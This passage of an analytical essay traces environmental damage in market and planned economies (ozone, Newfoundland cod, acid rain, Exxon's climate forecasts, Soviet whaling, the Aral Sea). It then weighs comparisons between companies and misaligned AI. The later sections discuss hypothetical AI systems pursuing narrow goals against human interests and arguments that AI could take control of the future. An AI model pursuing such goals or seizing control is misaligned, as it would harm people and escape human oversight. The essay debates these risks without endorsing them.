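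The beer game partly supports them. Sterman's benchmark uses the same simple rule that describes what the players did, but its costs are a tenth of theirs. The main difference is that the benchmark fully counts beer that has been ordered but has not yet arrived. So the players could have done much better by keeping track of those orders, which they were neglecting, without calculating an optimum.

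But the setting also explains why Smith's traders did well and Moxnes's fishery managers did badly. Smith's traders learned of a bad price within minutes, whereas someone who buys too many boats sees good results for years. Rules that respond to visible results work well in a market like Smith's but fail in a fishery like Moxnes's, and climate change is much more like the fishery.

### What smarter participants could fix

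How much of the harm comes from each of the two causes in premise 3, limited understanding and incentives, depends on how many people share the resource, so the experiments can't give a fixed percentage for each. Moxnes's fishery had a sole owner with no competitors, so misjudgement caused all of its overcapacity. In the earlier model with a hundred well-informed boats, incentives alone destroy 96% of the possible profit, so misjudgement can destroy little more. Familiarity with a resource doesn't remove the incentive to overuse it. In *Cooperation in a dynamic fishing game* (2015), experienced anglers shared a real pond that they could deplete by overfishing. They behaved as the theory of self-interest predicts, and fished equally hard whether many fish were left or few.

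For harms with millions of contributors, such as climate change, incentives are therefore probably the main cause of the damage, while ignorance matters more for the remedy. A government that closes a fishery to newcomers and sets a quota has ended the race, but its officials now face the same problem as Moxnes's participants. Voters who think steady emissions mean a steady climate will accept limits that are too weak. Incentives and ignorance also reinforce each other, because an industry that profits from delay has good reason to pay for misleading advice. *Challenges for sustainability* (2023) reports an experiment in which expert advice helped people conserve a resource, but most of the benefit disappeared when they also heard misleading advice in favour of waiting.

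More capable participants could avoid many of the errors in this kind of experiment, though AI models can also misjudge long-run depletion. More capable participants might also see sooner that everyone would gain from a binding limit. But they would still have an incentive to overuse the resource, and they may be better at finding ways around the limit.

In *The Human Governance Problem*, Atreides (2023) puts much more weight on ignorance, arguing that modern societies have become too complex for human minds to manage and proposing artificial general intelligence as a remedy. One of his examples is the Colorado River, where a 1922 compact led American states to allocate 15 million acre-feet of water a year, more than the river usually carries. A better forecast could have revealed the shortfall, but each state would still have wanted as much water as it could get, and a more intelligent adviser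 working for one state would have helped it take more.

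## Environmental records from market and planned economies

Environmental records show how much damage economies do and how long people keep doing it after they understand it. These records don't come from controlled experiments, because nobody can vary one cause in an economy while holding the others fixed.

### The scale of the damage

Fossil fuels released about 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1960, according to Ritchie and Rosado's *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026* (2026). The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, 0.4% less than in 2025. Emissions may not fall, however, since Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a drop of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. Changes in land use, such as clearing forests, add another 5.1 billion tonnes, more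 than in 2025 because dry weather in South-East Asia has fed peat fires. The total therefore rises from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, a record. At this rate, people will take less than four years to emit the 150 billion tonnes that would bring warming to 1.5°C.

The small dip in fossil emissions was mostly due to higher prices. The conflict in Iran closed the strait of Hormuz, oil became scarce and expensive, and emissions from oil fell by 1.9%, with the largest drop in China. Drivers responded to the higher price as the cannery does in Hayek's tin example. A higher price does make people burn less oil, but this one rose because of the shortage, not because of warming, and it will presumably fall when the tankers return.

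The damage extends beyond carbon. PIK's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), an annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, compares nine processes that keep the planet stable with a safe limit for each. People have pushed seven of them past the limit: climate, the health of the living world, land use, fresh water, flows of nutrients such as nitrogen, synthetic substances and, since 2025, ocean acidity. All seven are further past their limits than ever before. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) places climate, the living world, nutrients and synthetic substances in the high-risk zone. The exact limits are partly a matter of judgement, and who did the damage, or why, cannot be determined from the count.

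Economists have to put a price on environmental damage to compare it with what an economy produces. In *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011) priced the damage from American air pollution in 2002. They used a computer model to add one ton of each of six pollutants at each of about 10,000 sources. For each added ton, they estimated where the wind would carry it, how many people would breathe it, and how much illness, death and crop damage it would cause. They then multiplied each of these 60,000 results by actual emissions and added up the results, for a total of $184 billion. Most of this came from early deaths, which they valued at $6 million for an average worker, adjusted for the years of life lost.

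| Industry | Damage in 2002 ($ billion) | Damage per dollar of value added |
|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired power | 53.4 | $2.20 |
| Crop production | 15.3 | $0.34 |
| Livestock | 14.8 | $0.56 |
| Road haulage | 9.2 | $0.10 |
| Waste incineration | 4.9 | $6.72 |
| Sewage treatment | 2.1 | $4.69 |

Value added is what an industry's output sells for, minus the materials and services it buys from others. Depending on the assumptions about health and carbon, coal power's estimated damage ranges from $0.80 to $5.60 per dollar of value added. It is therefore uncertain whether the damage exceeded the industry's value added, but it was very large under all of these assumptions.

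Muller and colleagues warn that their results don't mean the country should close the industries whose damage exceeds their value added. Value added leaves out what customers would have paid beyond the actual price, and most people would pay far more than their bill to avoid living without electricity. The better conclusion is that these industries pollute too much, like the sooty factories that made 40 units when 30 would have been best. Sewage works, which are also on the list, have a misleadingly low value added because much of their benefit goes to people downstream who pay nothing for it.

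The main estimates left out carbon dioxide. Muller and colleagues did count it for power stations, at a central price of about $7.40 a tonne. In *Mandatory Disclosure Would Reveal Corporate Carbon Damages*, Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer (2023) used the Biden administration's figure of $190 and multiplied it by the direct emissions of about 15,000 listed companies. Most of these companies do not report emissions, so a data firm estimated them. According to the University of Mannheim (2023), the average damage was about 44% of operating profit, but the median was only 3.6%, because a few companies have very large emissions. At $7.40 a tonne, the same average would be under 2%. Some of the difference between the two prices is due to inflation, but most of it is because economists now expect each tonne to do more harm.

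Greenstone and colleagues say that nobody can divide the responsibility for this damage between the companies and their customers. The economist Paul Romer gave the Associated Press (2023) an example from his move from New York to Boston. Emissions from the removal lorry counted as corporate damage, but emissions from his own trip with some books did not. If the removal company had gone out of business because of the figures, he would have driven everything himself, and emissions would have been no lower.

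### Ozone

In the late 1920s, chemists working for General Motors wanted a refrigerant that would not poison people or catch fire when it leaked. They developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers later also used in spray cans and foam. For more than forty years nobody had reason to think the gases did harm. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields living things from ultraviolet light.

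This was a clear case of harm from ignorance, and people gradually changed course after they learned of it. Manufacturers called the theory unproven. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and on 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which every state has since ratified. Its members have phased out over 99% of the substances it controls, according to Connected to India's *WMO finds ozone layer remains on track to recovery*. The United Nations' weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the expected dates of recovery to the 1980 level as about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

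The Montreal Protocol also depended on unusually good incentives, since information alone was not enough. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites American government estimates from the 1980s that put the treaty's cost to the United States at $21 billion and its benefit at more than $3.5 trillion, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. Even acting alone, the country would have gained over $1 trillion, unlike a boat in the fishing game, which gains nothing by holding back on its own.

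The treaty gave countries with less to gain more reason to join. Members agreed to stop trading in the chemicals with any state that stayed out, and from 1990 richer members paid poorer ones for the cost of switching. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, which also helped. DuPont, the largest, publicly backed international limits in 1986 and was well placed to sell the substitutes.

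Some of those substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, do not harm ozone but do trap heat. Many trap over a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. A target that covered only ozone gave manufacturers no reason to avoid them. In 2016, governments agreed to cut these gases too.

### Northern cod

People have fished for cod off Newfoundland and Labrador since about 1500, and for most of that time they caught less than 300,000 tonnes a year. Factory trawlers from Europe arrived in the 1950s, and in 1968 the catch from the main stock, northern cod, reached about 800,000 tonnes. No state controlled fishing far from shore, so this was the tragedy of the commons as Gordon described it. By 1978 the catch was under 150,000 tonnes.

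Canada had by then claimed the sea out to 200 nautical miles, sent most of the foreign boats away and begun to set quotas for nearly the whole stock. That should have ended the race, but the government subsidised new boats and fish plants, and its scientists badly overestimated the number of cod. They based their estimates partly on the trawlers' hourly catch. Cod gather in dense shoals even when few are left, and crews had become very good at finding them, so the hourly catch stayed high while the stock shrank. Inshore fishermen, whose traps stay in one place, complained through the 1980s that the fish were fewer and smaller.

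The scientists recognised their error in 1989 and advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes. With thousands of jobs at stake, the government set it at 235,000. On 2 July 1992, with the spawning stock down to perhaps 1% of its earlier size, the government closed the fishery, putting about 30,000 people out of work. Ministers hoped to reopen it after two years, but the government did not lift the ban until 2024, when it set a limit of 18,000 tonnes.

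Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers (1994) examined the records and found overfishing a much better explanation than unusually cold water, which some scientists had blamed. Both causes in premise 3 contributed to the overfishing. Rivalry between fleets caused most of the damage before 1977. Afterwards Canada was in much the same position as the sole owners in Moxnes's experiment, who also bought too many boats and learned too late. But ministers had the correct advice when they made the 1989 decision, so ignorance doesn't explain it. A low quota would have eliminated jobs that year, and its benefits would have come after the next election.

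### Sulphur from power stations

Coal-fired power stations release sulphur dioxide, which forms acids and fine particles that can travel hundreds of miles. From 1970, American law limited the concentration of pollutants in the air around each plant. This at first encouraged utilities to disperse their pollution, and many complied by building taller chimneys, which sent the sulphur to other states. The local concentration was a proxy objective that left out people further downwind.

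By the 1980s researchers had good evidence that acid rain was killing fish in lakes in the north-eastern United States and Canada. The utilities disputed how much of the damage they had caused and fought proposals to make them pay. In 1990 Congress capped total sulphur dioxide emissions and issued permits that power stations could trade, much like the licences that Plott had tested. According to Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins (2013), emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while generation from coal rose by a quarter. Compliance also cost the utilities much less than the government had forecast.

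The permits were only partly responsible for the fall in emissions. Congress had deregulated the railways in 1980, which made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, and some plants would have switched to it anyway. The law also shows that Merton's unanticipated consequences can be good. Congress meant to protect lakes and forests, but most of the benefit came from preventing deaths caused by breathing fine particles, which it had barely considered.

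The cap was also far too high. Muller and colleagues estimated damages for 2002, when the trading scheme was already running at full scale, and found that coal power still did more harm than any other industry. At most plants, one more ton of sulphur caused more damage than it would have cost to remove. They calculate that an efficient limit would have cut the damage to less than a fifth of its actual level. Congress had no table of damages like Plott's and negotiated a round number, a cut of 10 million tons from the 1980 level. The scheme also allowed ton-for-ton trades, although a ton released upwind of a large city does much more harm than one released in a desert.

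### Carbon dioxide and the companies that forecast its effects

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet, and he thought a warmer climate might be pleasant. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the amount of carbon dioxide in the air would cause about 3°C of warming, which is close to what scientists think now. In 1992 governments signed a convention to prevent dangerous climate change.

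If ignorance had been the main cause of emissions, they should have started falling around then. Instead they have risen by about two thirds, and people have released more fossil carbon dioxide since 1990 than in all the years before. The science was about as good as it was for ozone, but stopping carbon dioxide emissions costs more, and no country can gain much by cutting its own emissions alone. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

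Oil companies are the hardest test of the claim that the harm was unintended. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared forecasts from the company's internal documents and its scientists' published papers, dated 1977 to 2003, with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate. On average they predicted warming of 0.2°C per decade, which is about what happened. *Are there similarities between the Corona and the climate crisis?* says a 1982 forecast has proved remarkably accurate and contrasts it with the company's public statements, which cast doubt on whether climate change was real, serious or caused by people. ExxonMobil denies that it knew the truth and hid it, and many of its scientists did publish their results, which counts in its favour.

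Nobody at Exxon wanted a warmer planet, but the company foresaw the harm and accepted it, like the board in the earlier example.

Competition explains part of this, since rivals would have sold much of the oil that Exxon left in the ground. But it does not explain the public doubt. Alaska's salmon canners had reason to welcome a rule that bound them all, because they would all be richer once the salmon recovered. A carbon tax would have made the oil industry as a whole poorer, because most of the people whom warming harms do not own oil companies. The companies therefore had no shared problem that a rule could solve. The victims faced the collective dilemma, because each had little reason to pay for a campaign.

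This narrows premise 3, because although harm still doesn't require malice, a company with a good forecast and a bad incentive may both cause harm and work to keep others from stopping it. It also matters for the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison of the fossil fuel industry to an AI system, because better knowledge inside the industry did not change what it pursued. It is hard to tell how much the doubt delayed action, because governments had their own scientists, who told them much the same as Exxon's told the company.

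### Damage without a market

The Soviet Union had no oil shareholders and few meaningful prices, yet its economy did similar kinds of harm. After the Second World War, its whaling fleets killed about 534,000 whales and concealed about 179,000 of them from the International Whaling Commission, according to Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham (2014), who used the reports of former Soviet biologists. In the Southern Hemisphere, the fleets killed more than 48,000 humpbacks but reported only 2,710.

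The Soviet Union had little use for so many whales. A ministry set each fleet an annual target, largely by weight, and crews earned substantial bonuses for beating it. When they did, the ministry tended to raise the target the next year. Crews killed whales faster than they could process them, and often threw much of the carcass overboard or let it rot. A whale counted towards the target whether or not anybody used it. Soviet biologists warned that the animals would disappear. In a story from the biologist Alfred Berzin's memoirs, someone appealed to the fisheries minister on behalf of future grandchildren, and he replied that they could not remove him from his job.

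Whales on the high seas were also a common-pool resource, so the case does not isolate planning as the cause. Fleets from Norway, Britain and other market economies had already reduced blue whales to a small fraction of their former numbers. The Commission's rules encouraged this. For years it set a single catch limit for the Antarctic, which all fleets raced to fill, like the students who rushed to trade before Plott's thirteenth deal. It measured the limit in "blue whale units", with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or six sei whales, so a crew that met a blue whale had good reason to take it, however few were left. But the race does not explain the waste. A company that had to sell its whales would have had no reason to kill animals it was going to throw away.

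The Aral Sea is a clearer case, because a single state controlled both the lake and the rivers that fed it. In 1960 it was the world's fourth-largest lake, covering about 68,000 square kilometres, and fishermen caught more than 40,000 tonnes a year. Soviet planners then diverted more and more of the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya to irrigate cotton. The fishery had collapsed by the early 1980s, and by 2007 the lake had shrunk to about a tenth of its original area. Wind carried salt and pesticide residues from the dry bed over towns that had once been on the shore.

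Philip Micklin, a geographer who studied the lake for decades, wrote in 1988 that Soviet specialists had expected it to shrink and that most of them thought the cotton was worth more than the fish. They had not foreseen the salt storms or the damage to drinking water and health, which were among the worst effects.

Soviet officials had a target for the cotton harvest but none for the level of the Aral Sea, although the state, as sole owner, should have counted every loss. People on the shore could not sue the officials or vote them out. The harm came from what the targets left out, and competition had little to do with it. Since 1991 five independent countries have shared the lake's two rivers, which adds a common-pool problem to the problem they inherited. Kazakhstan has still saved a small northern part of the lake. It finished a dam there in 2005 with a World Bank loan, after which the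 water became less salty and the fishermen came back.

### Commons that lasted

Although markets and states can both ruin a resource, Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that have kept shared resources going for centuries without dividing them into private property or handing them to a government. Farmers around Valencia in Spain have governed their irrigation canals under written rules since at least 1435, in a dry region where each farmer is tempted to take water out of turn. In the Swiss village of Törbel, private owners farm the fields, but the high pastures belong to the community.

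Fishermen at Alanya in Turkey worked out a newer system after conflict over the best spots became serious in the early 1970s. Each September they list the usable fishing spots, which are far enough apart that one boat's nets do not spoil another's catch, and draw lots for them. Each boat moves one spot east every day until January, and one spot west every day after that, so everyone gets a fair turn at the good spots. Anybody who takes the wrong spot does so in front of the person whose turn it is, so the system needs almost no policing.

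Ostrom compared these cases with others in which communities had failed, and drew out eight "design principles" that the lasting ones mostly shared.

| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource, and on what it includes | A Törbel law of 1483 denied rights in the pasture to outsiders who bought land in the village |
| Rules that fit local conditions | No Törbel family could send more cows up in summer than it could feed through the winter |
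| Most users can help to change the rules | Valencia's farmers elect the officials who run their canals |
| Users, or people who answer to them, watch for cheating | A Valencia farmer waiting for water keeps an eye on the farmer before him |
| Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences | Fines in the Spanish canal systems were usually low |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Valencia's water court meets every Thursday |
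| The government accepts the users' right to organise | Canadian officials ignored the rules of fishermen at Port Lameron in Nova Scotia, which weakened them |
| Large systems consist of smaller groups in layers | Nine irrigation societies in the Philippines formed a federation |

Most of this agrees with the laboratory results, in which groups did best when they talked first and then chose their own fines. The winter-feed rule also restrains Hardin's herdsman without dividing up the pasture. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás (2010) checked the principles against 91 later studies and found them well supported, though they suggested splitting some of them.

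These successes were on a small scale, however. Ostrom's communities had between 50 and 15,000 users, usually neighbours who expected their children to live beside one another. She deliberately left out resources whose users could do major harm to outsiders. The herdsmen of Törbel, for example, could ruin only their own pasture. Most victims of carbon dioxide emissions live elsewhere or are not yet born, and they have no say in the rules the users make. No one can exclude a country from the atmosphere either, so Ostrom's first principle cannot be met. The Montreal Protocol came closer to meeting her principles, because a few factories are easy to monitor and members could shut outsiders out of the trade.

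### Cheaper than coal

Competition has also started to reduce the damage. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) finds that clean technologies are spreading because they increasingly make economic sense compared with fossil fuels. Renewables overtook coal as the world's largest source of electricity in 2025 (Lempriere, 2026, *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*). According to Rhodium Group's *Rhodium Climate Outlook 2026* (2026), renewables made up 86% of the generating capacity built worldwide that year, and one in four new cars was electric.

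Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that the rise in energy demand would otherwise have caused, Carbon Brief explains. The Global Carbon Project describes this as meeting two thirds of the rise in demand. If growing demand would have added 600 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, for example, these technologies would prevent 400 million and the other 200 million would still be emitted. Emissions will fall for good only once these technologies offset more than 100% of the increase. The Energy Transitions Commission uses a stricter measure, by which clean electricity met about 40% of new energy demand in 2025. It expects about 2.5°C of warming on the present course.

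Solar panels became cheap largely because manufacturers got better at making them with practice. Over several decades, the price has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number ever made has doubled. After ten doublings at that rate, a panel costs about 11% (0.8¹⁰) of its original price. No planner could have listed in advance the thousands of small factory improvements behind this decline, and Hayek thought markets were good at finding improvements of this kind.

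But a company that makes the early, expensive panels pays for lessons that its rivals then use, so the benefit spills over, as in Pigou's example of scientific research. Private buyers alone would probably have bought far too few panels. Governments in Japan, Germany and later China paid for many of the early doublings through subsidies and guaranteed prices. China, where the state directs much of the investment, accounts for half of the emissions that renewables and electric vehicles now avoid worldwide. It also burns more coal than the rest of the world combined, as Max Roser of Our World in Data shows. China's economy mixes planning and markets so thoroughly that its environmental record is hard to attribute to either one.

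### Chosen cases and larger samples

People write histories of disasters and remarkable successes, and seldom of fisheries where nothing much happened. Newfoundland's cod are famous because the stock collapsed. Cod in the Barents Sea were also in serious trouble at the end of the 1980s, but Norway and the Soviet Union cut their quotas sharply. The stock recovered so well that Norway and Russia could allow a catch of a million tonnes in 2013, although it has declined a good deal since. Someone who chose that fishery as their example would write about sensible governments. Ostrom's examples of long-lived villages are biased toward success, because communities that failed in 1500 left fewer records.

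Even a well-documented case has no control case to compare it with. Nobody knows how much sulphur American plants would have released without permits, or whether DuPont would have found its substitutes without a treaty. The four market cases therefore support the claim that ignorance, incentives and omissions can each cause serious damage, but they provide little evidence of how often markets cause such damage.

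Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham (2008) compiled catch data from more than 11,000 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. By 2003, fisheries in which each fisherman owned a fixed share of the catch were about half as likely to have collapsed as the rest. This supports the theory that secure shares remove the incentive to race to catch fish before others do. But governments did not assign the shares at random, and they may have started with fisheries already in good condition. Costello and his colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing similar fisheries, and the advantage remained.

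The division of Germany is about as close as history comes to an experiment comparing markets with planning. In the late 1980s East Germany released roughly five million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year and West Germany about one million, although the East had only a quarter as many people. Geology explains some of the gap, because the East depended on brown coal, but prices explain little of the rest. West German emissions had been much higher until 1983, when public alarm about dying forests led the government to order large power stations to clean their smoke. East Germany had made its pollution figures a state secret in 1982.

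## The comparison of companies and markets with misaligned AI

Soviet ministries and American oil companies both pursued targets that left out the damage they did. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who helped to found the study of feedback and control, had already grouped such organisations with computers in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), describing bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood". He warned that people who entrust their decisions to a machine, whether of metal or of flesh, will get the right answers only if they ask the right questions. He likened the danger to fairy tales in which someone receives three wishes and must be very careful with them.

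Wiener's warning covered armies and government bureaus, which earn no profit, so it was about delegation in general. Most later writers applied it only to companies, and they drew very different lessons.

### Strawberries, paperclips and oil

In 2017 Elon Musk described an imaginary AI system built to pick strawberries. As it improves itself, it covers the earth with strawberry fields and wipes out humanity as a side effect. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) compared this system to Musk's own industry, in which start-ups try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors. He wrote that technologists who feared such a system had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Chiang worried about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He wanted companies to recognise the consequences of their behaviour, but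 he did not want to abolish capitalism. In a later interview, quoted in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, he said that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism.

In a talk the same month, Charles Stross (2017), another science fiction writer, called companies "very old, very slow AIs" and looked to their history for clues about the future of the newer kind. Whether a company brews beer or sells insurance, it has to make money, or it will go bankrupt or a larger rival will take it over. AI researchers call such a goal instrumental, because achieving it helps with almost any other goal. Stross therefore saw companies as real versions of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns all the metal it can reach into them. He added that the match is imperfect because a company also serves its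 stated purpose and the wishes of whoever is running it.

Stross thought regulation was the main check on companies. Seat belts were not standard in cars in the 1950s, and the law changed that. But regulators often come from the industries they oversee, and they often act late. The European Union's rule about website cookies arrived in 2011, when it would have been useful in the mid-1990s. Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) endorsed the talk and, much like Chiang, suggested that technology billionaires project onto computers their fear of the businesses they nominally control.

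Stuart Russell applied the idea to the fossil fuel industry in a Financial Times column that the NZ Herald reprinted. He said that "we" gave the industry the fixed objective of maximising its profit, "and it has won". He called it a machine with human components that had outwitted the rest of the human race. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) attributes the same fault in AI to the way engineers specify an objective and leave the machine to work out how to achieve it. He argues that there is very little chance that anybody can specify the objective completely outside a laboratory or a board game. He would rather build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and keep looking for evidence of it. In the column, he compares this change to a carbon tax, which also adds something that the original objective omitted.

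Russell assumes that people gave the industry its objective. A talk published by Edge describes companies and nation states as intelligences whose goals emerge without anyone choosing them, and may differ even from their owners' goals. These are different faults, because an oil company that maximises profit is doing what its shareholders asked, but a bank whose managers chase bonuses at the shareholders' expense is not. AI researchers worry about both, because developers may choose a bad objective, and training may produce a system that pursues something other than the objective they chose.

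According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl also counts democracies, religions and cultures as existing superintelligences because they can do what no individual can. He warns engineers that digital systems that work apart from people are dangerous because they lack the feedback that keeps a system stable.

Companies fit the comparison better than markets do. A market as a whole has no identifiable objective, whereas a company has accounts, a board and some ability to carry out a plan. Russell's example, the fossil fuel industry, falls awkwardly between the two. Its companies compete for customers, and state-owned companies, which answer to governments as well as to markets, produce about half of the world's oil. The industry has sometimes acted together, especially in politics, but "it has won" makes it sound more unified than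 it is.

### Whether companies are the real danger

People have used this similarity to argue that companies are the real danger, that AI is no more dangerous than companies, and that the danger from AI is credible because it has precedents. These conclusions are in tension, so the similarity alone can't establish all of them.

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2018) argued against Chiang's version of the claim that companies are the real danger. He agreed that companies and future AI systems are alike in that both are optimisers unlike humans, and that either may have information about what people value without acting on it. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on this.

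Alexander argued that the likeness between companies and misaligned AI is no reason to dismiss AI risk. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in that both run on nuclear fusion, but nobody concludes that stars are the "real" fusion plants and that engineers will therefore never build one. If anything, stars are evidence that fusion works. Similarly, a company that damages the world by pursuing a narrow goal is some reason to expect trouble from other systems that pursue narrow goals.

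He also rejected the claim that fear of AI is projection. Therapists who diagnose projection too quickly can do harm. When a woman says that her husband hates their children, for example, a therapist might suggest that she unconsciously hates them herself, when in fact the husband is abusing them. The claim also doesn't fit the history, since the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the worry, and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it, before Silicon Valley's billionaires did. Even if every billionaire were projecting, we would learn nothing about AI from it, just as the misconduct of film stars who speak out about global warming has no bearing on what carbon dioxide does.

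Some readers defended Chiang in the comments, saying that his subject was capitalism and that he used AI only to introduce it. This is true of most of the essay. But Chiang also writes that fears about AI, though probably genuine, need not "reflect a real threat", and he attributes them to the character of technologists instead. Alexander is right that this argument fails.

Two of Chiang's other arguments don't depend on projection, and Alexander's post hardly deals with them. One is that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could take almost any form, such as a mathematician that spends all its time on abstract theorems. Alexander's readers replied that if a superintelligence could take a billion forms, nearly all of them would need to be safe, and that even a mathematician with enough power might turn everything within reach into a bigger computer to prove better theorems.

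Chiang also finds it odd that a system could solve problems beyond any human yet never ask whether its plan is a good idea. His account of companies suggests how this could happen. He says the people who run a company are capable of that kind of insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. Similarly, an AI system could understand that people don't want a planet of strawberry fields, but if its training rewarded only producing strawberries, that understanding might not affect what it did.

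Chiang's conclusion follows only if powerful AI is also a long way off. He offered some evidence for this in 2017, when the best-known AI system could play Go superbly but no robot could walk into a kitchen and scramble eggs. This premise has nothing to do with companies, and it is less plausible now that AI agents complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day.

A more modest version of the claim is defensible. Companies do measurable harm today, as the estimates for American air pollution showed, and it is reasonable to spend more effort on a harm that is already happening than on one that may never happen. But setting that priority requires comparing the size and probability of the two harms, and a similarity between their causes does not establish either. The similarity also does not justify singling out companies, because the Soviet whaling fleets, which had targets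 and bonuses but no shareholders, belong in Wiener's class as much as Exxon does.

One of Alexander's readers made what may be the best case for taking Chiang seriously: the organisations most likely to build a very powerful AI system are companies that mainly seek profit, so the faults of companies are part of the risk from AI. In this argument, companies are a cause of the risk rather than an analogy for misaligned AI, and the AI in question works inside markets.

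### An argument that would condemn companies too

The most careful argument from companies to the safety of AI comes from Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, first sets out the usual case that AI could destroy humanity:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably be disastrous for people, because nobody knows how to specify good goals or how to install them reliably.
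3. Systems with such goals would be able to take control of the future, quickly or gradually.

Grace then replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" in the argument. Companies pursue goals, and nobody knows how to write a corporate goal that covers everything people care about, or how to make a company stick to it. Companies can also do things far beyond any individual's ability. By the same reasoning, companies should already be on their way to ruining the future. Grace agrees that they cause real problems, but people do not generally think those problems threaten human survival.

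She anticipates the reply that companies are different because they consist of people who can restrain them, or because they are not clever or coherent enough. If so, she says, anyone making the case against AI has to mention these features and show that AI lacks them. This is a valid criticism of the three-step argument, because an argument that leads from true premises to a false conclusion even once is incomplete wherever it is applied.

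Grace's comparison doesn't prove that AI is no more dangerous than companies. It would do so only if whatever has kept companies within bounds would also restrain AI, which she doesn't claim. She ends by calling the risk to human survival a reasonable concern, although she can't see how anyone would come to think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

The record of companies is also less reassuring than it first appears. The East India Company began as a trading firm and ended up ruling much of India, with its own army, taxes and courts. It took control of the future from the people who lived there, and lost power only when the British government took over in 1858, after a huge rebellion. Companies have existed on a large scale for only a few centuries, and much of the harm from the oil they have sold is still to come. The record also could not include a company that destroyed humanity, because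 no one would have survived to observe it.

Grace argues that many useful systems are what she calls pseudo-agents, which push in a direction but don't take every opportunity to advance a goal, as the system in the usual case for disaster does. She imagines AI systems that try to maximise Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. Everyone buys an incredible amount from Amazon and wonders whether it is too much, but killing people is never the best strategy. Taking over the world requires a lot of effort and resources, and whether a goal justifies the attempt depends on how much is needed.

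Companies are good evidence that pseudo-agents can be powerful and profitable. Grace expects buyers to prefer AI systems of this kind, because a relentless maximiser would often do things its owner did not intend. But buyers have much less reason to object to side effects that fall on other people, as with Pigou's soot, and she accepts that they will probably choose more relentless systems than would be best for society. The comparison with companies suggests that AI will cause harm roughly like that in her Amazon story, which is of a kind people already know. This prediction holds only as long as AI systems remain like companies in the ways that matter.

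### What a company cannot do

Companies greatly outperform individuals at work that people can divide among themselves, such as designing a modern airliner, which no engineer could do alone. They have much less of an advantage at work that one mind has to do. A large company that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have hired one of the world's best players, but it would not have played much better than that player. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, won a game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet.

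A small calculation shows why adding people helps so little. Suppose the quality of a person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A company asks a number of people for one idea each and uses the best.

| People asked | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 |
| 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 132 |
| 1,000,000 | 149 |

A single mind whose ordinary ideas scored 150 would do slightly better than the million people. The calculation also overstates what the company can do, because it assumes that everybody thinks independently and that the manager recognises the best idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a committee of professionals would probably have rejected. A professional commentator at first took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

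Extra staff don't speed up thinking that has to happen in sequence. A company can do an enormous amount of work in a year, but people still have to read, meet and sign before each decision. This is one reason governments, which are also slow, can usually keep up with companies. An AI system could do a great deal of work and also respond in seconds.

The people who work in a company also restrain it. Tobacco companies sold a product that killed their customers, but no tobacco company could have carried out a plan that killed its own employees and their families, because the employees would have refused. Self-interest deters lesser crimes too. A director who ordered the murder of a rival would risk prison, while most of the profit would go to the shareholders.

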